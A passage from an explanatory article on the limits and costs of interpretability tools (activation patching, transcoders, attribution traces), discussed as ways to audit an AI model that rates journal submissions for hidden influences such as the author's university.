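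Patching can detect this error, but it is much slower. To locate the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui tested two positions in each of 62 layers, with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair, for a total of 12,400 lines of verse. That was far less data than a comparable experiment with steering vectors needed, but the confidence interval for the strongest effect still ran from 48 to 78 per cent.

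A negative result from patching can also be misleading, because several components may contribute to the same effect, like the five attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B. To use patching on the review form, an experimenter would also need a second version of each paper that differs in only one respect, such as the number of participants. Producing these versions is feasible for testing the system in advance but not for checking each new submission.

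Transcoders could show why the model favours a 6, which the other tools leave unexplained. A trace might lead from the rating back to features for a small sample or for the author's university. Ma and Rui compare the resources needed to train transcoders to those needed to train the model a second time. Other researchers can reuse trained transcoders, as Hanna and Ameisen did for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they studied only its behaviour, because the transcoder set they used stopped at 14 billion.

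A trace can also mislead because features with a small share of the total influence can still decide the output. Hanna and Ameisen calculated the share of the total influence on a model's choice of article that passed through features for the coming noun. It was higher when the model correctly chose "an", but never large. They think much of the influence came from features that favor both articles and so don't help to choose between them. In a review, features for the author's university might likewise have a small share of the total influence and still change the rating from a 6 to a 7. To find out, an investigator would have to switch those features off and see whether the rating changed.

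These tools also require access to the model's hidden states. A journal that runs an open model could use all of them, but one that pays for a commercial model would normally see only the model's text, and often just a summary of its reasoning. That journal would have to rely on the developer for any internal checks, though it could still decide the order of the form.
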